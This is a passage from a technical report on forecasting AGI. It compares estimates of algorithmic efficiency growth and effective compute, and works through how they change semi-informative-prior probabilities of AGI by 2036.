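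Hernandez and Brown did the same for image recognition. Davidson used their 44-fold gain on ImageNet between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year, to set his X. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a faster rate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses as a baseline. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 630-fold, more than ten times the gain Hernandez and Brown found.

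In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year and a 22,000-fold gain in total. The estimate covers only pre-training, but most forecasters start from it.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

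Newer estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, collected them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter article. The highest estimate is from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. The 6-fold figure in the table is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

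| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's own guess, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

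The ranges don't all mean the same thing. The range of 2 to 50 for the Rosetta Stone paper spans different families of models, while Ho's is an 80% interval around a personal judgement that he says might change from day to day. MIRI's range of 2 to 200 is an 80% interval around Scher's overall expectation of 20-fold, which also draws on other evidence.

The disagreement is partly about which gains to include. The 2024 estimate covers only the period before developers learned to scale up post-training for reasoning models. Ho and Berg estimate that, on some benchmarks, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about ten times the pre-training compute. Later studies include some of this gain, but developers publish so little about post-training that nobody has a reliable trend for it.

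A bigger difference is between catching up and moving the frontier. Scher asks how quickly the computation needed for a score falls after someone first reaches it. Developers who are catching up know that the score is possible, and they can distil a larger model into a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. But distillation helps only with what the larger model can already do. It doesn't let a developer who has trained models with up to 10^25 FLOP build a more capable one with the same 10^25. No existing model can be distilled into AGI, so a forecaster of AGI needs the gain at the frontier, which Scher says explicitly his figure doesn't measure.

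The data are also thin. For each score level on a widely used benchmark index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The slopes range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold gain a year. The median is 16-fold, and a mean with weights that Scher chose by judgement is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, did about as well and took roughly a fifth of the computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 244-million-fold in a year.

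On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Scher's result came from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for poor algorithms. Scher removed both and got 44-fold instead of 57-fold, with the median still at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the figures overstate real gains, because developers train newer models to do well on benchmarks and reasoning models save on training partly by using more computation each time they answer a question. Even so, their estimates were close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the commenter predicted that a year later someone would match its score with about 3 × 10^23, nearly 13 times less.

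Estimates that agree may not support one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months and notes that they measure different things. Two measure the cost of training a model, and the third measures the cost of running one. A cheaper way to run models does not change the effective compute of a training run.

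The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check on the rate at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 15 points per tenfold increase. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would take 8.6-fold annual growth in effective compute. If the best models' training compute grew fivefold a year, as the record did, efficiency would have grown only 1.7-fold. But most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is at most 1.6-fold growth a year and leaves 5.5-fold for efficiency.

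This check favours figures between about 2-fold and 6-fold over 10-fold or more, but it isn't decisive. Newer models tend to have both more computation and better algorithms, so the slope of 6.5 may include some of the benefit of better algorithms. If it does, an order of magnitude of computation is worth fewer than 15 points, and efficiency must have grown faster than the check suggests.

### The same FLOP buys more

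The case for adjusting compute for efficiency is clearest when two models were trained with about the same amount of computation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, with about as many FLOP as GPT-3. It scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Epoch AI infers from the difference that efficiency grew 2- to 5-fold a year. If only physical operations count, the newer model adds no trials, as if developers had made no progress toward AGI between the two.

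GPT-5 is a more important case because it was the leading model of its day. Its final training run set no record in FLOP but probably set one in effective compute, so the adjusted series includes a step toward AGI that the physical series omits.

Effective compute fits Davidson's idea of a trial well, since computation is only a proxy for the level of AI technology. If the same computation now yields a better system, a count of physical operations alone has become a worse proxy.

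The source of the gain is less clear than its name suggests. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart but have fairly similar designs. If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain so much, and he follows the researcher Beren Millidge in giving a large role to better data. Developers once trained on raw text from the web. They now filter it, generate synthetic data for the skills they want, and buy more data from outside companies. One of these, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. For a count of effort, it may not matter whether a gain comes from better design or better data, but data written by other models depend on the computation that trained those models.

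### Gains that grow with the run

Multiplying FLOP by a single number assumes that better algorithms help small and large runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They describe the gain from a new algorithm with a function f(C). If reaching some performance takes compute C with the old algorithm, it takes only C/f(C) with the new one. A single number describes the gain only if f is constant, because larger runs gain more when f rises with C.

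The study changed one part of the design of current language models at a time, such as the method that adjusts the model during training, and measured the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was common before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Adding estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and models that activate only some of their parts at a time brings the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

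Gundlach and colleagues then varied the size of the models. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTMs they replaced at an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, gives early Transformers a 352-fold advantage. A later correction to how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training text multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Transformers and the later correction, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of that total in logarithmic terms.

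On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was a few inventions that helped more as runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses numbers from an earlier version of the paper, calculates how fast efficiency would have improved without larger runs. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as computation grew. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled every 13 months, and almost all of that improvement would have come from the switch to Transformers.

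Effective compute also depends on which architecture is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that activate only some of their parts at a time and are trained with more computation each year. These models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. If physical computation grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute grows 6.7-fold with LSTMs as the reference and 4.1-fold with ordinary Transformers, a difference of about 49 trials a year for the same models.

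Efficiency grew 63% while computation grew 4.1-fold, so efficiency rises with about the 0.35 power of computation, and effective compute measured against LSTMs is close to physical computation raised to the power 1.35. Raising compute to a fixed power leaves the probability of AGI unchanged, as it did for duplicated research. Gains from scale can therefore make effective compute grow faster without adding any information to the forecast beyond what FLOP already provides.

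These experiments used small models, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the extrapolation from LSTMs covers about five orders of magnitude. The study has no experiments on data and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much recent progress. There is also evidence of fast progress at a fixed, modest level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This figure measures time, though, so part of the gain may come from using chips better rather than from needing fewer operations.

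Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless accept that the usual formula, in which capability depends on efficiency multiplied by computation, is wrong. They offer an extreme alternative to show what is at stake:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raise A alone to 1,000 and it stays at 10,000, because the run is too small to use the better algorithms. Under the usual formula it would have risen to 100,000. Raise both to 1,000 and it reaches a million. If the truth is anywhere near this, gains in efficiency would mostly stop when training runs stopped growing, and a forecast that let efficiency triple every year during a shortage of chips would count progress that could not happen.

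They also give a reason to doubt so strict a limit. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers who faced a lasting shortage of compute would have more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, as university groups already do. Nobody has observed a leading laboratory in that position, so we can't determine from past progress how much efficiency would grow without more FLOP.

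### Nothing to measure before 2012

Past growth (H) has to be measured from the start date to now, and Davidson mainly starts in 1956. The efficiency series for modern AI begin around 2012. No one can extend them back by the same method, because it requires a score that both old and new systems can reach, and no 1950s program could get a meaningful score on a language benchmark. The record for chess programs is longer but covers only one narrow task.

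A forecaster who wants to start in 1956 must therefore guess, and reasonable guesses differ widely. The price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. If algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much, as Grace found in the areas she studied, they add 5.5 to 11 orders of magnitude to H. At the ImageNet rate of 1.7-fold a year, they would add about 15 over the same 64 years, and at threefold a year they would add 30. Davidson's H in physical computation is 17.7, so the correction could be anywhere from a third of that to nearly twice as much.

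Starting the count in 2012 avoids the guess, but it discards 56 years in which people tried and failed to build AGI. It also means choosing the start date to suit the data, though that date should depend on when serious attempts began.

Researchers also calculate efficiency from models' benchmark scores, which the isolated forecaster isn't supposed to know. Using effective compute may still be sensible, but the result is then no longer a pure starting point, and adjusting it later for impressive benchmark results would count the same evidence twice.

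### Counting research twice

Researchers raise efficiency by having ideas and testing them on chips. If a forecaster counts efficiency gains and also counts the researchers or the chips, the forecast includes the same work twice.

Davidson initially gives 30% of the weight to calendar years, 30% to researcher-years, 30% to computation and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. If computation means physical operations, research effort affects only the 30% on researcher-years. If it means effective compute, and the record for physical computation grows fivefold a year while efficiency grows threefold, efficiency supplies about 40% of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. About 12 of the 30 points on computation then also depend on research effort, so a forecaster who meant to give research 30% has given it about 42%, or about 48% if efficiency grows tenfold a year. Davidson's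 conversion would also need to change, because X already includes the 44-fold gain on ImageNet as researchers' work.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, researchers, AI systems and computation for experiments combine into research effort, which raises efficiency. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. They estimate that research effort has too, because the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold. If so, a given percentage increase in research effort has produced about the same percentage increase in efficiency, and the efficiency series nearly duplicates the research effort series.

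The estimate is rough. Cunningham and colleagues don't know how laboratories divide their spending between people and chips, so they assume that effort tripled. They also leave out the compute that laboratories now use to run AI systems as programmers, which was small when Ho and colleagues made the efficiency estimate but has since grown very quickly.

The overlap is worst for research compute, because chips used for experiments would count once as FLOP and again through what researchers learned from them. If research compute triples each year and the experiments run on it triple efficiency, their product grows ninefold, the square of the growth in research compute. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports supporting research from the University of Chicago, which found that the improvements that help most at large scale were roughly the ones that took the most computation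 to find and check.

The objection is much weaker for the largest training run, because the FLOP in a final run are mostly separate from the experiments behind its methods. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about a tenth of research compute, so counting only the physical FLOP in the largest run leaves out the other nine tenths. Multiplying that FLOP by efficiency adds what those experiments achieved, and still counts each chip about once. A forecaster can consistently use effective compute for the largest run and give no weight to a separate count of researchers, or count researchers and physical research compute and leave efficiency out.

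### Lowering the requirement or raising the supply

A forecast can treat better algorithms as reducing the compute AGI requires or as increasing the compute available. Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimates how much computation AGI would take with 2020 algorithms, then lowers that requirement as algorithms improve. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) keeps the requirement fixed and measures the supply in effective compute.

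Let R be the computation that AGI would take with the algorithms of the reference year, S the physical computation of the largest run, and A the gain in efficiency since then. On Cotra's approach, a run is large enough when

S ≥ R/A.

On Davidson's approach, it is large enough when

S × A ≥ R.

Multiplying both sides of Cotra's condition by A gives Davidson's. Suppose R is 10^32 FLOP, and by some later year developers can afford a run of 10^30 FLOP and efficiency has risen a hundredfold. Cotra would say that the requirement has fallen to 10^30, and Davidson would say that the supply has reached 10^32. Both would find the run just large enough. A forecaster who lowered the requirement and also raised the supply would count the hundredfold gain twice, treating it as ten-thousandfold.

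The same holds when the requirement is uncertain. In the formula for counting trials, a forecaster can either add the orders of magnitude gained in efficiency to past growth and window growth, or shift the whole range of possible requirements down by that amount. Both methods give the same probabilities, as long as prior difficulty is stated for the algorithms available at the start date.

Since the arithmetic is the same, an error in the rate of efficiency growth affects both approaches in the same way. Cotra's original forecast had a median of around 2050. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated that rate. She had deliberately lowered her estimate of it, partly because she was concerned that progress on benchmarks overstates progress on real tasks. Davidson made a similar reduction in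 2023.

Davidson's version adds a single scale for all systems. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the model ranks every AI, present or future, by the effective compute used to train it, and assumes that more effective compute means more intelligence. Davidson estimates that a system that could do all human jobs would need between one and nine orders of magnitude more effective compute than one that could do 20% of them, with about four most likely. At 15-fold growth a year, four orders of magnitude take 3.4 years. His model, in which AI systems speed up research and rising investment pays for larger training runs along the way, gives about three years.

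The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses effective compute as its axis of progress. It places capabilities at points along the axis and forecasts how fast developers will reach them through larger training runs and research, including research done by AI systems. A chip shortage would delay developers and AI-accelerated research would speed them up, but neither would change where the capabilities sit on the axis. Forecasters have to base those positions on what existing systems can do.

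A single axis works only if the gain from better algorithms is the same at every scale. If the gain grows with the size of the run, the two approaches need different numbers until the largest run is big enough for AGI. Suppose present algorithms are 100 times as efficient as the reference for a run of today's size, and 10,000 times as efficient for a run large enough to produce AGI. Cotra's requirement should then fall 10,000-fold, while Davidson's supply rises 100-fold today and by more as runs grow. Both approaches still give the same date for when a run becomes large enough. But a forecaster who applies the gain measured on present models at every scale will predict too late a date for AGI.

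The error can also lead forecasters to expect AGI too early. Forethought mentions a study of filtering, in which developers discard poor training text. Filtering helped small runs, but the benefit shrank as computation grew, until using all the text was better. Someone who applied the gain measured on small models to a run of 10^30 FLOP would overestimate the benefit of filtering.

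## How each choice moves the probability of AGI

Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI, and 15% if it is a 1% increase in the largest training run. The differences between these estimates depend on how fast he expects an ordinary research field to grow and, in some of his compute models, on late start dates.

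For example, when he counts researcher-years, he assumes that the first-trial probability of 1/300 a year applies to a field growing at an ordinary 4.3% a year. He estimates from a count of peer-reviewed papers that AI research has grown by 11% a year, although other sources imply anything from 3% to 21%. The logarithm of 1.11 is 2.5 times the logarithm of 1.043, so each calendar year of AI research counts as 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 become 159, the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. If the field had grown by 4.3% a year, the probability would have stayed at 4.2%.

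The same method applies to computation. With X = 5, the largest run grows by 0.091 orders of magnitude, or about 23%, in an ordinary year. Between 1956 and 2020 it grew by three times as many orders of magnitude per year, so those 64 years count as 193 ordinary years. The 16 years to 2036 count as 37 if the largest run costs $100 million and 69 if it costs $100 billion, which gives a 6.9% or 12.3% probability of AGI by 2036.

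The prior difficulty B is therefore 299 years multiplied by the growth the forecaster expects in an ordinary year. Nobody has measured that growth for any compute series, and a forecaster who changes series has to decide what growth to assume for the new one.

### Three rules for the prior difficulty

One option is to keep B at 27.3 orders of magnitude for every series. This is reasonable for someone who believes AGI requires a certain amount of growth in one particular series, but it is harder to defend across series. At recent rates, the price of computation would take about 160 years to fall by 27.3 orders of magnitude, while the effective compute of the largest run would grow by that much in 23 years. Using the same B for both therefore implies two very different beliefs about how hard AGI is.

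A forecaster can also rescale B to the average past growth of each series. If the series has grown by H orders of magnitude in T years, its average pace is H/T, and B becomes 299 × H/T. For the largest run in 2020 the pace is 17.7/64 = 0.276 orders of magnitude a year, so B is 82.5. This rule treats the pace of the series so far as normal, and only a change of pace can then move the result away from the calendar forecast. To see this, write a for the pace during the forecast period divided by the past pace, and w for the length of the period in years. Then F = a × w × H/T. Put this and the new B into P = F/(B + H + F), divide through by H/T, and the result is

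P = aw/(299 + T + aw).

The formula does not depend on the size of H. With a = 1 it gives the calendar forecast, and with a = 2 each coming year counts as two.

The last option is to drop B, so that P = F/(H + F). This is the continuous form of Laplace's rule, which *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes as a repair to the original. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 2/3 that the next decade will be quiet too. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, and it approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil take that limit. After T years without a success, they put the chance of no success in the next t years at 1/(1 + t/T), so the chance of at least one is t/(T + t). Replacing years with orders of magnitude gives F/(H + F).

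An argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives the same formula. If the present is a random point in the total growth that AGI will need, then H is equally likely to be any fraction of that total, and the chance that the total is at most H + F is F/(H + F). *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on LessWrong, compares Gott's argument with Laplace's rule.

Dropping B gives an odd result early on. After the first tenfold increase over one dollar's worth of computation in 1956, the forecaster would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the next tenfold increase. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when there was good reason to expect a long wait, unless the record of failure is long enough to outweigh that expectation. The largest run grows by about 21 orders of magnitude between 1956 and the end of 2026, which is less than a B of 27.3,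 so the original belief still matters. The result without B is best read as an upper limit on what the method can give for a particular H and F, because any positive B lowers it.

For the largest run in 2020, and assuming a $100 million run by 2036, the probability of AGI is 6.9% if B is kept, 3.2% if it is rescaled and 15.9% if it is dropped. The 3.2% is lower than the 4.2% from calendar years because Davidson's low-spending case assumed a slowdown, with the record run size growing by 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, compared with an average of 0.28 since 1956.

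### The series side by side

The table below applies all three rules to each series, first from the end of 2020 to 2036 and then from the end of 2026 to 2036. The probabilities were calculated for this report with the formula, although a few of them match Davidson's.

- For the largest run, H and F from 2020 are Davidson's. The record at the end of 2026 is taken as 10^27 FLOP, which fits the press reports about the chips behind GPT-6 Astra. F then comes from Epoch AI's fivefold growth a year. A second version assumes fivefold growth until the end of 2030 and 2.5-fold after that.
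- For research compute, H is one order of magnitude higher than for the largest run. This assumes that the run's share of the total has fallen tenfold since 1956, which is a guess. F from 2020 assumes that the share stays constant at low spending, and F from 2026 assumes that research compute triples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025.
- For world capacity, Hilbert and López's growth of 61% a year for general-purpose computers stands in for the whole period from 1956 to 2036 in the 2020 forecast. The 2026 forecast uses that rate until 2007, then moves to the stock of AI chips, about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and lets it grow 2.5-fold a year.
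- For the price of computation, Davidson's 11 orders of magnitude to 2020 and 2 more by 2036 give the first forecast. The second adds the fall since 2020 and assumes that chips keep delivering 49% more per dollar each year.
- For effective compute, efficiency triples every year from 2020 onward, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training. Before that it grows by an assumed 0.25 orders of magnitude a year from 1956, or 16 in total, close to what the ImageNet rate would give.

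| From the end of | Series | H | F | B kept at 27.3 | B rescaled | B dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Calendar years | 64 years | 16 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 20.0% |
| 2020 | Largest run, $100 million | 17.7 | 3.3 | 6.9% | 3.2% | 15.9% |
| 2020 | Largest run, $100 billion | 17.7 | 6.3 | 12.3% | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| 2020 | Research compute | 18.7 | 3.3 | 6.8% | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| 2020 | World capacity | 13.2 | 3.3 | 7.5% | 4.2% | 20.0% |
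| 2020 | Price of computation | 11.0 | 2.0 | 5.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| 2020 | Largest run, $100 million, effective | 33.7 | 11.0 | 15.2% | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| 2020 | Research compute, effective | 34.7 | 11.0 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 24.0% |
| 2020 | World capacity, effective | 29.2 | 10.9 | 16.2% | 6.2% | 27.2% |
| 2026 | Calendar years | 70 years | 10 years | 2.6% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| 2026 | Largest run, fivefold a year | 21.2 | 7.0 | 12.6% | 5.9% | 24.8% |
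| 2026 | Largest run, slower after 2030 | 21.2 | 5.2 | 9.7% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| 2026 | Research compute | 22.2 | 4.8 | 8.8% | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| 2026 | World capacity | 14.5 | 4.0 | 8.7% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| 2026 | Price of computation | 12.5 | 1.7 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| 2026 | Largest run, fivefold a year, effective | 40.0 | 11.8 | 14.9% | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| 2026 | Research compute, effective | 41.0 | 9.5 | 12.2% | 4.2% | 18.9% |
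| 2026 | World capacity, effective | 33.3 | 8.8 | 12.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |

(For calendar years B is 299 years, so keeping it and rescaling it are the same thing.)

The rule for B affects the probability of AGI more than the choice of compute series does. From the end of 2026, if B is kept and compute is measured in physical operations, the largest run gives a probability of 12.6% with fivefold growth, while research compute and world capacity each give just under 9%. Changing the rule for B changes the probability for any one of these series by a factor of four or more.

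World capacity in the 2020 forecast gives exactly the same result as calendar years when B is rescaled, because the inputs assume a constant growth rate. For the same reason, the price of computation gives results from 2026 that are within half a percentage point of those for calendar years, whether B is rescaled or dropped.

The inputs for world capacity are the weakest. The switch in 2007 from counting all general-purpose computers to counting AI chips makes past growth look slower than it was for the machines AI researchers used. An error in H hardly matters unless B is dropped, in which case the result is 28% if H is 10 and 20% if H is 16.

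### What better algorithms add

In Davidson's low-spending case, switching from physical operations to effective compute raises F from 3.3 to 11.0, because a threefold gain in efficiency every year adds 7.6 orders of magnitude over sixteen years. The effect on the probability of AGI depends on the past gains included in H and on whether B also changes.

A forecaster who counts only measured past efficiency gains would add 1.6 orders of magnitude to H, because Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain on ImageNet between 2012 and 2019. With B at 27.3, the probability is 19%, nearly three times the 6.9% for physical operations. If efficiency had tripled every year from 2012, H would rise by 3.8 orders of magnitude and the probability would be 18%.

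Both figures assume that algorithms did not improve between 1956 and 2012, which can't be right. If algorithms have improved by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year since 1956, H is 33.7 and the probability is 15%.

B should then change as well. Someone in 1956 who gave AGI even odds after 27.3 orders of magnitude of physical growth would have expected algorithms to improve along the way. Measured in effective compute, the same belief is a larger number. If B grows in proportion to H, from 27.3 to 52.1, the probability falls to 11%. (This is a milder correction than the full rescaling in the table, which starts from the calendar and sets B at 157. It gives 5.4%, up from 3.2% in physical operations.)

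About two-thirds of the apparent gain from 6.9% to 19% is now gone. The rest comes from acceleration, because efficiency grows by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year in the forecast but by only 0.25 a year in the assumed past. If efficiency had instead tripled every year since 1956, H would be 48.2, B in the same proportion would be 74.6, and the probability would be 8.2%, not much more than the physical figure.

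That small gain arises because, in the low-spending case, the record grows more slowly than in the past and steady progress in algorithms partly offsets the slowdown. The effect reverses from the end of 2026, when physical computation is growing fast. Fivefold growth is 2.3 times the average pace of the record since 1956, while a threefold gain in efficiency is only 1.8 times the assumed average for algorithms, so including efficiency makes the acceleration smaller. With B rescaled, the ten-year probability is 5.9% measured in physical operations and 5.3% in effective compute.

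A forecaster who says that better algorithms make AGI more likely by 2036 has to claim either that progress in algorithms has sped up much more than growth in computation has, or that AGI is the same number of orders of magnitude away whichever unit is used. Nobody has data from before 2012 to support the first claim. Keeping B assumes the second, and it is hard to see why it would be true.

### Start dates and virtual successes

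The start date and the number of virtual successes matter more when effort is measured in compute than in calendar years, because more failed trials have accumulated. Davidson's late start for compute is the first training run of 10^21 FLOP. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.4-fold a year, the largest training run passed that level in about 2016.

The formula used so far assumes one virtual success. With v virtual successes it becomes

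P = 1 − ((vB + H)/(vB + H + F))^v,

which for v = 0.5 is

P = 1 − ((B/2 + H)/(B/2 + H + F))^0.5.

The second table, also calculated for this report, gives the probability of AGI in the ten years after 2026 if the record grows fivefold a year.

| Start date | Virtual successes | B kept at 27.3 | B rescaled | B dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1 | 12.6% | 5.9% | 24.8% |
| 1956 | 0.5 | 8.7% | 4.9% | 13.3% |
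| First run of 10^21 FLOP | 1 | 17.3% | 3.6% | 53.8% |
| First run of 10^21 FLOP | 0.5 | 14.1% | 3.5% | 32.0% |

A late start raises the result when B is kept, since H falls from 21.2 to 6. It lowers the result when B is rescaled, because the average pace since 2016 is already 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Fivefold growth is only slightly faster than that, so the next ten years count as 12 instead of 23. Dropping B gives a 54% chance of AGI by 2036, but only because the forecaster ignores six decades of failure and has no prior belief to replace them. Anyone who prefers a late start date therefore needs a serious estimate of B.

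The drop from 12.6% to 8.7% with half a virtual success somewhat overstates the effect, because halving v also changes the forecaster's belief in 1956, which no longer gives even odds at 27.3 orders of magnitude. Davidson points out that a forecaster who lowers v should raise the first-trial probability to compensate. To restore even odds at 27.3, the term vB in the formula has to be a third of 27.3, or 9.1, which gives a probability of 9.9%.

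Davidson reports effects of about this size. With X = 1 and high spending, half a virtual success lowers his 2036 estimate from 22% to 13%, while his low estimates barely change. The two adjustments roughly cancel in his overall view. Allowing for half a virtual success lowers his central figure for compute from 15% to 13%. For researcher-years, a start in 2000 would raise the central figure from 8% to 10% and the high one from 15% to 25%.

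A very early start date lowers the probability of AGI, but by much less if years are weighted by progress. With calendar years, a start in 5000 BC gives about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability, but this assumes that a Bronze Age year brought as much progress as 2019. Davidson instead weights each year by technological progress, using French income per person as a guide. Everything before 1956 then counts as 139 modern years, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 3.1%, compared with 4.2% for a 1956 start. An early start makes little sense for computation, because nobody had a digital computer before the 1940s.

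### If growth slows after 2030

Limits on chips and money will probably stop the record from growing fivefold a year at some point. If that happens at the end of 2030, and the record then grows only as fast as the stock of AI chips, F falls from 7.0 to 5.2 and the ten-year probability from 12.6% to 9.7%.

The loss is modest because the fast years come first. They run from 2027 to 2030 and contribute 2.8 orders of magnitude, more than half of the total. They account for 5.4 percentage points of the 9.7, and the six slower years account for the remaining 4.2. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

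Spending on the largest run could even level off after 2030. The run's compute would then grow only because computation gets cheaper, at 49% a year. In that case, F is 3.8 and the probability is 7.3%.

With B rescaled, the same three cases give 5.9%, 4.4% and 3.3%, all above the 2.6% from calendar time. The record has grown about twofold a year on average since 1956, so even 2.5-fold growth is faster than average, and a year of it counts as 1.3 past years. A year of 49% growth would count as just over half a past year. A slowdown after 2030 would therefore end an exceptional period, but the following years would not be slow compared with the field's whole history.

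The result in effective compute also depends on how fast algorithms improve when chips are scarce. If efficiency keeps tripling after 2030 while the record grows 2.5-fold, keeping B gives a probability of 12.9%, against 14.9% without the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows. If growth in efficiency slows in the same proportion as growth in the largest run, the probability is 11.5%.

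### Combining several definitions

Most forecasters will be unsure which definition of a trial is right, so the obvious approach is to average across definitions. Davidson starts with equal weights on calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and gives three reasons to change them. Definitions that rest on speculation should get less weight, and definitions that take in more information about AI research should get more. Calendar years should also get more weight if the forecaster had fast-growing fields in mind when choosing the first-trial probability, because the 1/300 then already includes the effect of fast growth, and using computation would count it twice. This is essentially the argument for rescaling B.

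The weights should also change with the evidence. If one definition made AGI likely by 2020 and another made it unlikely, the absence of AGI favours the second. Davidson illustrates this with a red button. One theory says that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and a rival theory says that the button never makes a sound. Someone who gives each theory half of the weight and never updates would put the chance of a sound at 25% on every press, and so at 58% over three presses. This contradicts their belief that there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound.

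With one virtual success, the probability in 1956 of no AGI by 2020 is B/(B + H) under each definition. It is 82% for calendar years, 65% for researcher-years and 61% for the largest run with X = 5, but only 24% for the largest run with X = 1, where B is 5.5. The update multiplies each definition's starting weight by this probability, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

Davidson tests this by giving half the weight to calendar years and half to one other definition, with high spending in the compute cases. After the update, the largest run with X = 5 has 43% of the weight, and the combined probability for 2036 falls from 8.4% to 7.8%. With X = 1, its weight falls to 23% and the combined probability falls from 13% to 8.3%. The evolutionary anchor, which starts late, gains weight, and the combined probability rises slightly, from 13% to 14%. So the update mainly reduces the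 weight of definitions under which AGI should already have arrived.

The same calculation from the end of 2026, with a third of the weight on each of calendar years, researcher-years and the largest run, gives similar results. If the number of researchers keeps growing by 11% a year and the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, the ten-year probabilities are 2.6%, 5.0% and 12.6% respectively. Their plain average is 6.7%. The update lowers the weight on the largest run to 28% and the average to 6.2%.

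Reweighting works only if the forecaster keeps B. If the forecaster rescales B, every definition gives the same probability of no AGI so far, 299/(299 + T), so the failure to build AGI is no evidence about which definition is better. If the forecaster drops B, the formula has no starting belief and can't be used to work out how surprising the failures were.

Davidson applies the same method to the possibility that AGI can't be built. In one test, he gives this possibility an initial probability of 20%. When effort is measured by the largest run, with X = 5 and high spending, that probability rises to 29% by 2020, and including it lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 13% to 8.9%. With X = 1, it rises to 50% and the 2036 estimate falls from 22% to 11%.

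### One trial for labour and compute together

An average treats researchers and computation as rival accounts of what drives progress, although laboratories need both. Davidson suggests, as future work, a single trial that is a 1% increase in

L^α × C^(1−α),

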